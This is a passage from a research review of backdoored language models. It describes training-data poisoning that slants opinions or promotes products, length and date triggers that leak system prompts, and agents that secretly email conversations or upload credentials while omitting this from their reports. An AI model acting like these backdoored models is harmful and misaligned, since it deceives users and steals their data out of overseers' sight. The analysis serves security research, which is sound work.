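On BIGPATENT, a set of US patents, 83.6% of the clean model's summaries were positive. The spun model's rate was 91.7% with the trigger but only 44.3% without it. The fourth part of the loss probably caused this drop by pushing ordinary summaries towards the negative label. A backdoor needs to stay hidden, but anyone who compared this model with a clean one on ordinary patents would see the change. Someone who had only the spun model might take the 47-point gap between its triggered and ordinary summaries as the size of the attack, although the triggered rate was only 8 points above the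 clean model's.

The choice of trigger mattered almost as much as the kind of text. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried fifteen common, rare and invented names as triggers. Eight raised positive summaries by 22 to 30 points, and the other seven by only 8 to 11. How common a name was does not explain the split, although all three invented names were in the stronger group.

### Passing the spin to other models

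An attacker may want to spin a model that someone else will train. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested three ways of doing this with positive spin on BBC news.

The most effective method was to poison the victim's training data. A spun model summarized the training articles with the trigger inserted, and the researchers kept the 79,960 summaries that were both positive and reasonably close to the reference summaries. They added these to the original data and trained a new model on the mixture. When the trigger was present, 53.7% of the new model's summaries were positive, 12.5 percentage points more than the clean model's. But the poisoned examples made up 28% of the training set, far more than most data suppliers could contribute unnoticed.

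When the attacker spun a general pre-trained model and the victim then trained it to summarize, the spin added 6.4 points. When the attacker spun a finished summarization model and the victim then trained it further on clean articles, the spin added only 3.6. Some of the spin survived in every case, but ordinary training removed most of it. The attacker's own training also weakened the spin when it went on too long. After 50% more steps, the summaries were slightly more accurate, but the share of triggered articles that got positive summaries had dropped from 65% to 49%.

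Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested two BART models. The rise was 19.8 points in the larger one, which had 406 million parameters, somewhat less than in the smaller one. They expected newer and bigger models to give better results, but by the time such models were common, attackers had an easier method.

### Answering an instruction that nobody typed

By 2023, language models could write slanted text on request, so the shortage of examples that had led to model spinning was over. Yan and colleagues built virtual prompt injection on this. The attacker chooses a set of requests X_t, such as all requests about Joe Biden, and an instruction p, the virtual prompt. The backdoored model M should then behave as follows, where x ⊕ p means the request with the instruction added:

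M(x) = a response to x ⊕ p, if x belongs to X_t

M(x) = a response to x, otherwise

To produce the training data, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write varied requests about the topic. They added the virtual prompt, which asked for a subtly more negative or positive tone where appropriate, to each request and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answer. Then they deleted the virtual prompt, leaving the original request and the slanted answer. A model trained on these pairs has to learn the missing instruction's effect from the answers alone. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the same principle, known as context distillation, to build a harmless test model that works whales into otherwise helpful answers when a trigger is present.

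Yan and colleagues attacked Alpaca 7B, an early open-weight assistant trained on 52,000 examples, by replacing some of those examples with poisoned ones. They then asked the model 200 new questions about the topic and had ChatGPT rate the sentiment of the answers. The clean model gave no negative answers about Biden. With 26 poisoned examples, 26% of the answers were negative, and with 52, or 0.1% of the data, 40% were. Ten times as many poisoned examples raised the share by only a few percentage points.

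The table below shows the results at a poisoning rate of 1%, or 520 examples. The third column is for the clean model when the user's request openly includes the instruction to be negative, and the last is for text-davinci-003 with the same open instruction.

| Topic | Clean model | Clean model, told openly | Backdoored model | text-davinci-003, told openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% | 44% |
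| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% | 34% |

The backdoored Alpaca model was more negative than a clean one told to be negative, and nearly as negative as text-davinci-003, the model that wrote its training examples. Alpaca followed instructions poorly but imitated answers well. The close match with text-davinci-003 also suggests why adding more poisoned data stopped making the answers more negative. Some test questions asked for plain facts or for Biden's achievements, and a model can hardly answer those negatively without ignoring the question.

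Yan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was the easiest topic because it was fairly new and the model had been trained on little text about it, while abortion was the hardest because the model had been trained on a great deal. Another of their experiments supports the view that existing material protects a topic. Alpaca's original data mentioned Biden only seven times, and with 260 poisoned examples, 44.5% of the answers about him were negative. Adding an equal number of ordinary answers about him cut the figure to 21.5%, and adding twice as many cut it to 13%. An owner could dilute an attack on a prominent politician this way, but not on every person, company and cause that an attacker might choose.

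The clean model was already positive in 82.5% of its answers about Biden and 82% of those about OpenAI, which left less room for a positive slant. The backdoor raised these rates to 93% and 97%. On abortion, it more than doubled the rate, from 35.5% to 73%.

### Side effects of the slant

The backdoor had little effect on topics related to its target. Yan and colleagues asked each model similar questions about nine related topics. The model that was negative about Biden became only 1.5 points more negative about Kamala Harris and 0.5 points more negative about Donald Trump. The largest spillover was 5.3 points, from OpenAI to its rival DeepMind, compared with 66 points for OpenAI itself. The models answered general requests about as well as before.

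Answers about the target topic got worse. GPT-4 rated their quality from 1 to 10, and the average fell from 7.3 to 5.3 for Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion. The loss was roughly proportional to the slant, at about one point for every 22 to 25 percentage points of increase in negative answers. The quality of text-davinci-003's answers fell by similar amounts when it received the instruction openly, so the drop seems to come from the bias itself rather than from clumsy training.

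A backdoored model can still give good answers that an average score doesn't reveal. Asked about Biden's position on gun violence, the clean model listed his proposals and scored 8. The backdoored model scored 7 with an answer that listed many of the same proposals, then added that many critics considered them insufficient and thought Biden had not done enough. The slant comes from this added criticism, and a reader could find critics who hold that view.

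Overall, bigger models were no safer from slant. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters, a 13-billion-parameter model was about as easy to slant as the 7-billion one. They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small number of added parameters, on models of up to 65 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, negative answers rose from 33% to 40.5% for Biden, from 61% to 72.5% for OpenAI, and from 16% to 28% for abortion, though for OpenAI the 13-billion model gave fewer negative answers than the 7-billion one. In a different task, in which the backdoor inserted a line into computer code, the 13-billion model was more resistant than the 7-billion one.

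The attack also worked on a commercial model. After Yan and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for the unpoisoned model.

### Recommendations and peer reviews

A slant can also favour a product. In *AutoBackdoor*, whose AI agent prepares and runs the whole attack, Li and colleagues trained models to recommend McDonald's whenever a request contained the phrase "fast food". They used 1,000 ordinary training examples and these numbers of poisoned ones:

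| Model | 10 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.67% | 88.95% | 96.34% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.29% | 92.84% | 94.16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.84% | 82.46% | 94.66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.05% | 97.96% | 98.72% |

GPT-4o, the larger version of the previous model, reached 99.85% with 200 poisoned examples. The attack does not require access to a model's parameters, since Li and colleagues backdoored both OpenAI models by uploading the poisoned data to the company's fine-tuning service.

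These rates probably overstate the backdoor's effect. An answer counted as a success if it named McDonald's in a natural way, and a clean model asked to recommend fast food will often do that. Some of the successes with ten poisoned examples may therefore have happened without the attack, and the paper's results include no clean-model rate to compare them with. The rates near 100% are more convincing, since a clean model would sometimes recommend other chains. Qwen2.5 learned this behaviour much better than the claim that McDonald's is an AI company, which it made less than half the time after 100 poisoned examples. The natural fit between the phrase and the company may also explain this difference.

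Li and colleagues also report a 98.66% success rate for political bias with 200 poisoned examples. They say little about what the biased answers contained, so the figure is hard to compare with Yan and colleagues' results.

Li and colleagues ran their most elaborate test on peer review, in which experts judge whether a conference should accept a research paper. They collected 2,247 papers and reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference, and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write reviews. The trigger was either a bland sentence praising the study's importance or a longer passage of the same kind. When a paper contained the trigger, the model was meant to recommend "strong accept" regardless of the paper's quality.

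The order of training made a large difference, apparently because a model has to be able to write convincing reviews before it can learn the backdoor. When the model learned both at the same time, the attack succeeded less than 23% of the time, even with half the data poisoned. When it first learned from clean reviews and then from a mixture with poisoned ones, the success rate with the short trigger was 8% at a poisoning rate of 10%, 21% at 30% and 56% at 50%. The longer trigger did slightly worse, with a maximum of 51%. The two-stage models also wrote better ordinary reviews, which agreed with GPT-4o's 65% to 85% of the time, compared with 21% to 52% for the one-stage models.

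Whoever submits the paper plants the trigger, so this attack needs a colluding author. That makes it less worrying for public opinion than a backdoor that fires on a politician's name, but very useful to the person who knows the trigger. It also needs so much poisoned data that someone who contributes a few reviews could not carry it out.

### Poisoned preferences

Many assistants go through a further stage called preference learning. The training data contains pairs of answers to the same request, with the one people preferred marked, and the model learns to give answers more like the preferred ones. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could use this stage to promote a name. In 3% of the pairs, they added a short, ordinary question to the end of the request as a trigger, and had GPT-4o mini add the name to the preferred answer. The targets were Tesla,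 Starbucks, Donald Trump and immigration.

They measured success as the increase in how often the name appeared:

attack success = f(triggered) − f(clean)

Here f(triggered) is the share of the poisoned model's triggered answers that contain the name, and f(clean) is the share for a clean model. This subtraction removes the problem that affects the McDonald's results. However, the measure counts mentions rather than praise, so it is closer to a measure of product placement than of opinion.

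Across 21 models, average success over the four targets ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5 9B to 81.9 for Qwen1.5 14B. Results also varied between targets for the same model. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned Trump 47 points more often, but immigration less than one point more often. Again, larger models were not consistently more resistant. Success rose among the Qwen2.5 models from 8 points at 500 million parameters to 78 at 14 billion, but fell among the Llama 2 models from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion.

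These rankings are less reliable than they look because the main experiment used only one trigger. With that trigger, Llama 3 8B mentioned Tesla 5.6 points more often, but the increase was 96.6 points when Fu and colleagues used a trigger that fitted less naturally into the request. A model that seems resistant may therefore have failed to detect the original trigger, an ordinary question at the end of a request.

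Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate r from 0.01% to 5%. For Tesla on Llama 3 8B, they fitted this relationship to the share of answers that mention the name:

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

In Fu and colleagues' formula, each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the share of mentions by about 4.2. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, mentions would rise by only about 15% from a starting level of 0.06%, which nobody would notice. This contradicts their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can greatly change a model. The formula also can't hold at high poisoning rates, since the version for Trump on the same model predicts mentions in 189% of answers at a rate of 3%.

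Forcing a name into answers also made them worse. GPT-4o mini compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the original data. It judged the clean Qwen1.5 14B's answers more helpful 58% of the time, compared with 26% for the version that promoted Trump. Qwen1.5 14B was among the easiest models to backdoor. Phi-2, which hardly learned the behaviour, became no less helpful. As with virtual prompt injection, quality fell more when the steering was stronger.

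### Tests from 2026

The three topics that Yan and colleagues chose have become a standard test. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) used them to test what an attacker can do who owns the model, here Llama 2 7B from 2023, and can poison as much of the training data as they like. GPT-5 nano rated how negative each answer was, and Das and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The clean model scored 0.13 on all three topics.

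With 5% of the data poisoned, virtual prompt injection raised negativity to 0.25 for abortion, 0.45 for Biden and 0.51 for OpenAI. The topics ranked in the same order of difficulty as Yan and colleagues had found. Poisoning all of the data gave 0.24, 0.44 and 0.49, so an owner with complete control gained nothing from the extra poison. The model's score on a general knowledge test did not change.

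The source of the examples seems to matter more. GPT-4 wrote them for virtual prompt injection. When Das and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 directly on slanted answers it had written itself, negativity at the 5% rate stayed between 0.11 and 0.15, hardly different from the clean model. With preference learning on Llama 2's own answers at the same rate, negativity reached at most 0.17 for abortion and 0.20 for OpenAI, but 0.61 for Biden, and the Biden model's score on the general knowledge test fell from 0.46 to 0.21. For an attacker who can poison only a little data, using a capable model to write the examples therefore looks more dependable.

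Das and colleagues also found that positive bias barely worked, since no attack brought the score below 0.10. Their scale may partly explain this, because it gives the best score to any text without negativity and so can't register a change from neutral to glowing. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers directly and found a large increase on the topic of abortion. Das and colleagues also suggest that positive bias was harder to train because the clean model assigned higher probability to the negative training answers than to the positive ones. That is surprising for a model whose own answers were so rarely negative, and it doesn't settle the question.

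*Under the Skin* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 11B, a model that accepts images as well as text. With a trigger modelled on virtual prompt injection, all answers were negative in sentiment; without it, none were. A single inserted word produced the negative slant only 19% of the time, but when the attacker's aim was refusal, the same kind of trigger made the model refuse 100% of requests. As with the older models in the BackdoorLLM benchmark, the difficulty seems to be learning the slant, not detecting the trigger.

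*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) departs furthest from earlier methods. The researchers told a teacher model to love a certain person, country or religion and to answer briefly, then gave it everyday requests unrelated to that subject, such as converting a temperature. They discarded every answer that mentioned the subject or showed a detectable liking for it, and trained other models on the rest. The remaining data looked harmless, but the new models acquired the preference. After training on Gemma 3's answers, GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan in 80% of answers about its favourite figure and the United Kingdom in 50% of answers about its favourite country. Models trained on clean data almost never gave either answer.

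These versions had no trigger. To add one, Draganov and colleagues had the teacher rewrite the requests with a hidden fondness for Reagan and answer them with a hidden fondness for Catholicism. They mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. The four models they trained named Catholicism as their favourite religion more often when the question mentioned Reagan. The trigger was not precise, because mentioning the United States also had some effect. Using Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the favourite worked much less well.

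This method needs far more poisoned data than virtual prompt injection. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and the triggered one was half poisoned. In a separate test without a trigger, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the proportion mattered more than the number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors planted in pre-training. Results were also hard to predict. Qwen3 14B chose Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%, while Gemma 4 12B chose Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%. A stated favourite is also a narrow measure of opinion, since a model that names Reagan might still write a balanced essay about him.

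None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026. Evidence that slant can be trained into a model now comes from several generations of models, including commercial ones, but the rates come from models smaller or older than those most people use.

### What the attacker has to control

Model spinning and virtual prompt injection both produce slanted text when a name or topic comes up, but they require different kinds of access.

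| | Model spinning | Virtual prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The training process itself, or a large share of the training data | A small share of the instruction-tuning data |
| How the attacker defines the slant | A classifier that scores text | An instruction in plain language |
| Source of slanted text | The victim model, guided by the classifier | A separate, capable language model |
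| Poisoned examples in the main data attack | 79,960 (28%) | 520 (1%), with a clear effect from 26 |

Someone who spins a model directly has to change its training code and needs a classifier whose vocabulary largely matches the model's. A model's owner could do this, as could a distributor who publishes finished models. An annotation contractor can't change the training code but could supply 52 poisoned training examples. Neither method requires control over what users later type, because users will mention the trigger name or topic on their own.

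Virtual prompt injection is also more flexible. A classifier can only reward a quality it has learned to recognise, and a model trained against it may rely on words like "fantastic". With a written instruction, an attacker can request a more specific slant, such as doubting a politician's competence but not her honesty. It is less certain that a model would learn such a narrow slant from a few dozen examples, since Yan and colleagues tested only broadly positive and negative tones.

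The results do not show which method produces the stronger slant. Spinning added 24 points on summaries of BBC news and virtual prompt injection added between 22 and 66 on answers to open questions, but a summary has to follow its article, which leaves the model less freedom. The two studies also used different judges of sentiment, and neither tested whether the slanted text changed anyone's mind. Because of the difference in access, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose testing a finished model with candidate trigger names, while Yan and colleagues propose filtering the training data.

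An attacker who owns the model can combine the two approaches, for example by having a capable model write slanted answers and then using a classifier to keep only the best. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov filtered their poisoned summaries with a classifier in 2021. Slanted text has since become easier to get, because any capable assistant that will follow the instruction can now write it for a few cents.

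## How can a backdoor disclose system prompts and conversations?

While a language model writes, it works from its context, which consists of the system prompt, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results the application has added. Some of this text is private, and a backdoor can make the model repeat it. (Extracting a model's training data is a different kind of theft.)

An attacker who enters the trigger and reads the reply can get the operator's system prompt and any documents the application has fetched. The reply can't normally contain what other customers wrote, because their conversations are not in the model's context.

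To steal a customer's conversation, an attacker needs the backdoor to activate while the customer is using the model. The model's reply goes to the customer, so the backdoor has to send the attacker a copy through an outbound channel, usually a tool call.

### Prompt stealing through poisoned pre-training

In an early test, described in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) examined whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that prints private text just by getting text into the pre-training data. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, and poisoned 0.1% of the data, or about 100 million tokens.

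Each poisoned document looked like a chat transcript in which the user's message ended with the trigger and the assistant repeated the message word for word. A real attacker would not know how the developer would format chats, so Zhang and colleagues used the formats of five other models. They then turned the poisoned models into assistants using clean instruction tuning and preference learning.

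They measured the share of the prompt that leaked:

leakage = (length of the longest common subsequence of prompt and output) / (length of prompt)

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Since a thief can try more than once, the researchers also took the best of ten outputs for each prompt. For comparison, they used a handcrafted request to extract the prompts of clean models.

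On the smallest model, the backdoor leaked slightly less than the handcrafted request did on a clean model. On the larger models, it leaked more, and the gap widened with repeated attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models learn such patterns more readily during pre-training.

The experiment is only indirect evidence that a backdoor can disclose a system prompt. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the attack with a secret in a system prompt, but in their sample training and test conversations, the model repeats the message the user has just typed, so an attacker would learn nothing new. The results show that a model trained to repeat text when triggered can still do so after clean post-training. They do not show that it would also repeat a system prompt the user can't see.

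Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, independently reproduced the basic effect. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and ran ten unrelated experiments in the same training run to save compute. They used about 0.1% of the data to plant this backdoor and another that produces gibberish. The model leaked a significantly larger share of its prompts when the trigger was present.

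### A trigger made of length

Wen and colleagues, whose news classifier changed its answers when an article was long enough, also used length as a trigger for stealing system prompts. In their poisoned examples, a long but ordinary question followed a system prompt, and the assistant announced the system prompt and copied it out. They used only ten system prompts, so the model could have memorised them all and recited one whenever the input was long.

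Wen and colleagues therefore tested the model with realistic system prompts that were not in the training data. They counted a leak only if the reply contained the whole prompt exactly. The threshold was 64 tokens, or roughly 50 English words.

| Input length in tokens | Exact leaks |
|---|---|
| 60 | 15% |
| 61 | 35% |
| 63 | 55% |
| 65 | 75% |
| 66 | 95% |
| 67 | 100% |

The model had learned a general rule, "copy the current system prompt", which also works on prompts that an operator writes long after the attack. Whenever its output introduced a system prompt, the copy that followed was correct, so the failures at shorter lengths happened because the backdoor didn't activate. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests about twenty trials at each length, so the exact percentages are rough, but the climb from 15% to 100% is much too large to be chance.

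A model might reconstruct part of a realistic system prompt by guessing, because such prompts contain familiar phrases. To rule this out, Wen and colleagues replaced the system prompts with random strings of characters, after searching the web to check that the strings did not appear there. The model was less likely to copy these strings exactly, but its accuracy was still high once the input passed the threshold. Since the model could not have guessed the strings, it must have been copying them from its context.

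### Why the boundary is blurred

The model was trained never to leak at 63 tokens and always to leak at 64. It leaked in more than half of the trials at 63, however, and did not leak in every trial until 67, probably because of how language models encode position.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which work by comparing the tokens of a text with one another. This comparison alone doesn't register word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same. Many open-weight models solve this with rotary position embedding, which rotates the vector for each token by an angle that grows with the token's position. If q is the vector for a token at position m, k is the vector for a token at position n, and R stands for the rotation, the comparison gives this score:

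score = (Rₘq)ᵀ(Rₙk) = qᵀRₙ₋ₘk

Only the distance n − m remains in the result. A long text contains larger distances than a short one, so the model has the information it needs to detect length. But a distance of 64 produces almost the same rotation as a distance of 63, so the model has to learn a sharp cut-off from a signal that changes gradually.

Wen and colleagues checked that distance was the signal by changing the position numbers of short news articles but not their words. They gave articles of 30 to 60 tokens to the classifier whose threshold was 90 tokens.

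| Change to the position numbers | Articles labelled "World" |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| 40 or 80 added to every position | 24.2% |
| Distances doubled | 81.7% |
| Distances tripled | 100% |

About a quarter of the articles belonged in "World" anyway, so adding a constant had no effect. Tripling the distances stretched even a 30-token article over 87 positions, close to the threshold, and the backdoor fired every time. The researchers also padded short articles with 50 dummy tokens that the model was set to ignore. This had no effect, so the physical length of the input does not trigger the backdoor.

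Clean models also encode input length, but the information fades in later layers. Wen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell long inputs from short ones using the model's internal state at each layer. By layer 34 of the clean model, the classifier ranked a random long input above a random short one 90% of the time, compared with 100% at every layer of the backdoored model. Fine-tuning on the poisoned data had apparently trained the model to carry the length information through to its output.

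If the backdoor doesn't activate reliably near the 50-word threshold, an attacker can type a few extra words. The bigger problem is that honest users also write messages of more than 50 words. Some of them would soon see the system prompt, and the operator would hear about it.

An attacker could choose one exact length instead, but neighbouring lengths would sometimes activate the backdoor too. Extra training examples near the boundary made it sharper, but the backdoor became somewhat less reliable at lengths that had worked before. Wen and colleagues also combined the length condition with a rare string. At first the model relied too much on the string, which is easier to detect than length, and responded to it even in short inputs. With more training examples near the boundary, it learned to require both conditions.

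Such a backdoor may be hard to find, since existing scanners mostly missed the length trigger in the news classifier. The prompt-stealing version also partly survived later fine-tuning on another task.

### What the backdoor adds for a prompt thief

Many models without a backdoor will reveal their system prompts if someone asks cleverly enough. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models and told each model never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to get the models to reveal the code. It succeeded with 296 of them, or 82%.

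A model counted toward the 82% after a single successful attempt, however many had failed before it. The 100% that Wen and colleagues measured at 67 tokens is a rate per attempt, so the two figures are not comparable. The captured secret was also a short code, whereas the backdoored model reproduced complete system prompts.

The backdoor's main advantage for a thief is that one harmless question of the right length is enough when the trigger is length. Persuading a model without a backdoor can take many attempts, and an operator who reads the logs may notice them. The advantage would grow if developers got better at training models to keep secrets, because the backdoor doesn't depend on persuasion.

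The damage from a leaked system prompt depends on what the operator put in it. Serpa and colleagues cite the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes security standards, which warns operators not to treat system prompts as secret or store passwords in them. If an operator follows this advice, a leak might expose carefully written instructions to a competitor, but it would not expose a database password.

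### Sending a conversation out by email

A length trigger is also useful for stealing other people's conversations, because conversations get longer without any action by the attacker. Wen and colleagues trained a model to behave normally until a conversation passed a certain length, then add a tool call to its reply that would email the conversation to the attacker.

The researchers simulated conversations of different lengths and checked whether the model produced the tool call, and whether the email contained the real conversation.

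| Conversation length in tokens | Trials | Tool call produced | Conversation leaked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 700 or more | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

The 75% in the last row is 24 of 32 conversations. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to almost 90%, but the contrast with short conversations is still clear.

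"Leaked correctly" overstates what Wen and colleagues tested, because they compared only the first 30 tokens of the email with the conversation. That is about 4% of a 700-token conversation, and it comes from the beginning, where people are less likely to have said anything private. A model that copied the opening and then skipped or invented the rest would have passed. The earlier results make accurate copying plausible, but a system prompt may be much shorter than a long conversation.

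The test also ended when the model wrote the tool call, so it doesn't show whether a real application would accept and run the call in the form the model learned. Wen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and don't claim that the attack would reliably steal whole conversations.

### Topic words that open the user's stored data

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) describes Back-Reveal, an attack that steals data an application has stored about its user. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it as a specialist assistant, for example for people who care for a relative with Alzheimer's disease. The trigger is a combination of one to five words that such people would naturally use, in any order and anywhere in the request.

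The attack assumes that the model runs as an agent with two common tools. One reads the session memory, where the application keeps details such as the user's name, location and earlier conversations. The other fetches information from the web. When the trigger words appear, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It reads the session memory, as a helpful assistant might do anyway.
2. It puts the data into a web request that looks like an ordinary search.
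3. The request goes to the attacker's server, which poses as a source of information.
4. The server stores the data and returns a useful text on the user's topic.
5. The agent uses that text to answer the question.

The user gets a good answer and has little reason to suspect anything. Many applications show only a shortened web address or a summary of what a tool did, so even a user who checks may not see the stolen data.

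Zhang and Pei tested three open-weight models in three subject areas, with 1,000 triggered requests for each combination. They measured false activation on 5,000 general requests. The table shows the range of activation across subject areas.

| Model | Activation, one trigger word | Activation, five trigger words | False activation, one word | False activation, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3–94.7% | 97.9–98.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
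| Mistral Nemo 12B | 95.2–95.5% | 98.3–98.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 96.2–96.6% | 98.7–98.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

With three or more trigger words, the false activation rate was at most 0.2%. Scores on a general test of conversation quality fell by less than 1%, so an ordinary evaluation would not have exposed the backdoor.

The low false activation rates come from an easy test, because general requests rarely concern Alzheimer's care or the other subjects and so seldom resemble the trigger. A harder test would use requests on the right subject that contain only one of two trigger words. Without that test, it is unclear whether the models learned the exact combinations or react to the subject as a whole. The difference may not matter much to an attacker who wants data from everyone interested in the subject.

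For their activation rates, Zhang and Pei counted a success when the model called the memory tool and then sent a request to the attacker's server, whether or not the request contained the right data. Their measure is therefore closer to the "tool call produced" column in Wen and colleagues' results than to the "leaked correctly" column.

The attacker needs a great deal of training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Zhang and Pei used 50 trigger combinations in each subject area and 2,500 examples for each combination, or 125,000 triggered examples per area. A model's distributor can produce this many, but a contractor who supplies part of someone else's training data could hardly add that many unnoticed. The same analysis calls Back-Reveal strong evidence that the attack is feasible, but not that it is common. All the user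 data in the experiments was synthetic, and the tools ran in a closed test environment.

### How much would leak over several turns?

A session memory may hold only a few details when the backdoor first fires, so Back-Reveal also tries to get the user to reveal more. Suppose someone asks about care homes for their mother. The attacker's server returns accurate information and mentions that prices depend on region and insurance. This leads the agent to ask where the family lives and how the mother is insured. When the user answers, the next request to the server contains both facts.

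The user's answer may not include any trigger words, but the server's text does, and the agent repeats some of them in its reply. Those words are then part of the conversation and can set off the backdoor again on the next turn. Applications often filter the text they retrieve. To get past these filters, Zhang and Pei trained a separate model to phrase the hints inconspicuously, and 81% to 87% of the resulting texts got through the filters they tested.

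Zhang and Pei did not observe how much data a whole conversation would leak. They estimated it from the measured rates, for an invented user with ten personal details, such as name, age and email address. Each successful turn was supposed to yield two new details. The probability p that a turn succeeds was the activation rate multiplied by the share of server texts that got through the filters:

p = 0.970 × 0.812 ≈ 0.79

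If the turns are independent, the expected number of details after five turns is:

2 × 5 × 0.79 = 7.9

This agrees with the figure of about 7.8 that Zhang and Pei report. But the formula they print is a different one:

2 × (p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) ≈ 5.2

In the printed formula, p³, for example, is the probability that the first three turns all succeed, so the formula describes an attack that stops permanently at its first failure. The reported figure is based on an attack that can fail on one turn and resume on the next.

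The estimates for less cooperative users are also inconsistent. Zhang and Pei multiply p by c, the probability that the user keeps talking and the trigger words stay in the conversation. These are the expected numbers of details after five turns:

| c | Reported | Independent turns | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| 0.75 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

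For values of c below 1, the reported numbers fit neither calculation.

Neither model describes the attack very well. If a filter blocks the server's text, no new trigger words enter the conversation and the next turn may fail too, which favours the printed formula. But a user still asking about care homes will probably use trigger words again and restart the attack. Both models also underestimate the chance of success on the first turn. The data leaves with the outgoing request, before the server's reply reaches any filter, so the first theft succeeds about 97% of the time if the memory holds anything worth taking.

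Zhang and Pei call their estimate an upper bound because it assumes a user who answers every question. In their sample conversations, a language model played the user and was told to give any personal detail the assistant asked for. Real people might refuse, change the subject or leave. Zhang and Pei did measure that a backdoored agent will read its memory and contact the attacker when the trigger appears, but it is a reasonable guess, not a measured result, that the agent could then collect most of a person's profile.

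### What the user is told

An agent usually reports what it has done, and its user may read the report instead of checking each tool call. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoored agent would mention stealing its user's credentials. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on conversations about software tasks. The trigger was the date in the system prompt. Once it reached a chosen year, the agent was supposed to upload the credentials by adding a command to its normal work.

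The backdoored models issued the malicious command on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others. At least 95% of the time, they issued it together with the command the user needed, which makes it easier to overlook. In the main test, none of their replies mentioned the malicious command. They learned this omission from the training data, where the researchers had inserted the command into normal conversations and left the replies unchanged. When the researchers showed the original 4- or 8-billion-parameter model the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its responses.

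A date trigger helps an attacker get a backdoored model past inspection, because tests that use an earlier date don't activate the backdoor. After the chosen date, every request activates it.

The success rate is higher than the 75% in the email experiment, but the task was also easier. The model only had to memorise one malicious command, much as a backdoored summarizer memorises a fixed sentence. To email a conversation, the model has to copy text that differs for every user. Using a fixed command also made detection easier. A monitor that checked tool calls before they ran caught every instance, but this does not show how well it would detect varied commands.

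Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 versions of the smaller model to find out how much poisoned data the attack needs. With fewer than 750 poisoned examples, no version learned the backdoor reliably, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, most versions that had enough clean data learned it. As in the pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

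Clean training examples helped keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored versions issued the command on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 did. Too much poison can therefore cause an agent to steal data without the trigger, which makes the attack easier to catch.

### Leaks planted through someone else's training

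In Back-Reveal and SilentCall, the attacker trains and publishes the model. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can also plant a data-leaking backdoor in an agent that someone else trains. Developers often train agents on recordings of another agent doing tasks such as online shopping or customer service. The researchers added recordings in which the agent encountered a trigger and sent confidential user information to an outside server. A small number of these recordings was enough to make the trained agent leak information in more than 80% of triggered tasks while still doing its normal work.

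The trigger in these attacks can be part of a web page or a tool's output, where the user may never see it. Putting the trigger on a page and waiting for the agent to visit gives the attacker another way to activate the backdoor without taking part in the conversation.

Poisoned pre-training data alone can also plant a harmful action. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that such a backdoor survived clean post-training and succeeded more often in larger models, although the largest had only 4 billion parameters.

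Boisvert and colleagues point out that a backdoored agent could do harm even if its operator restricted its web access. It could delete data or change who has permission to see it, and it could leak data by email if the operator allowed it to send messages.

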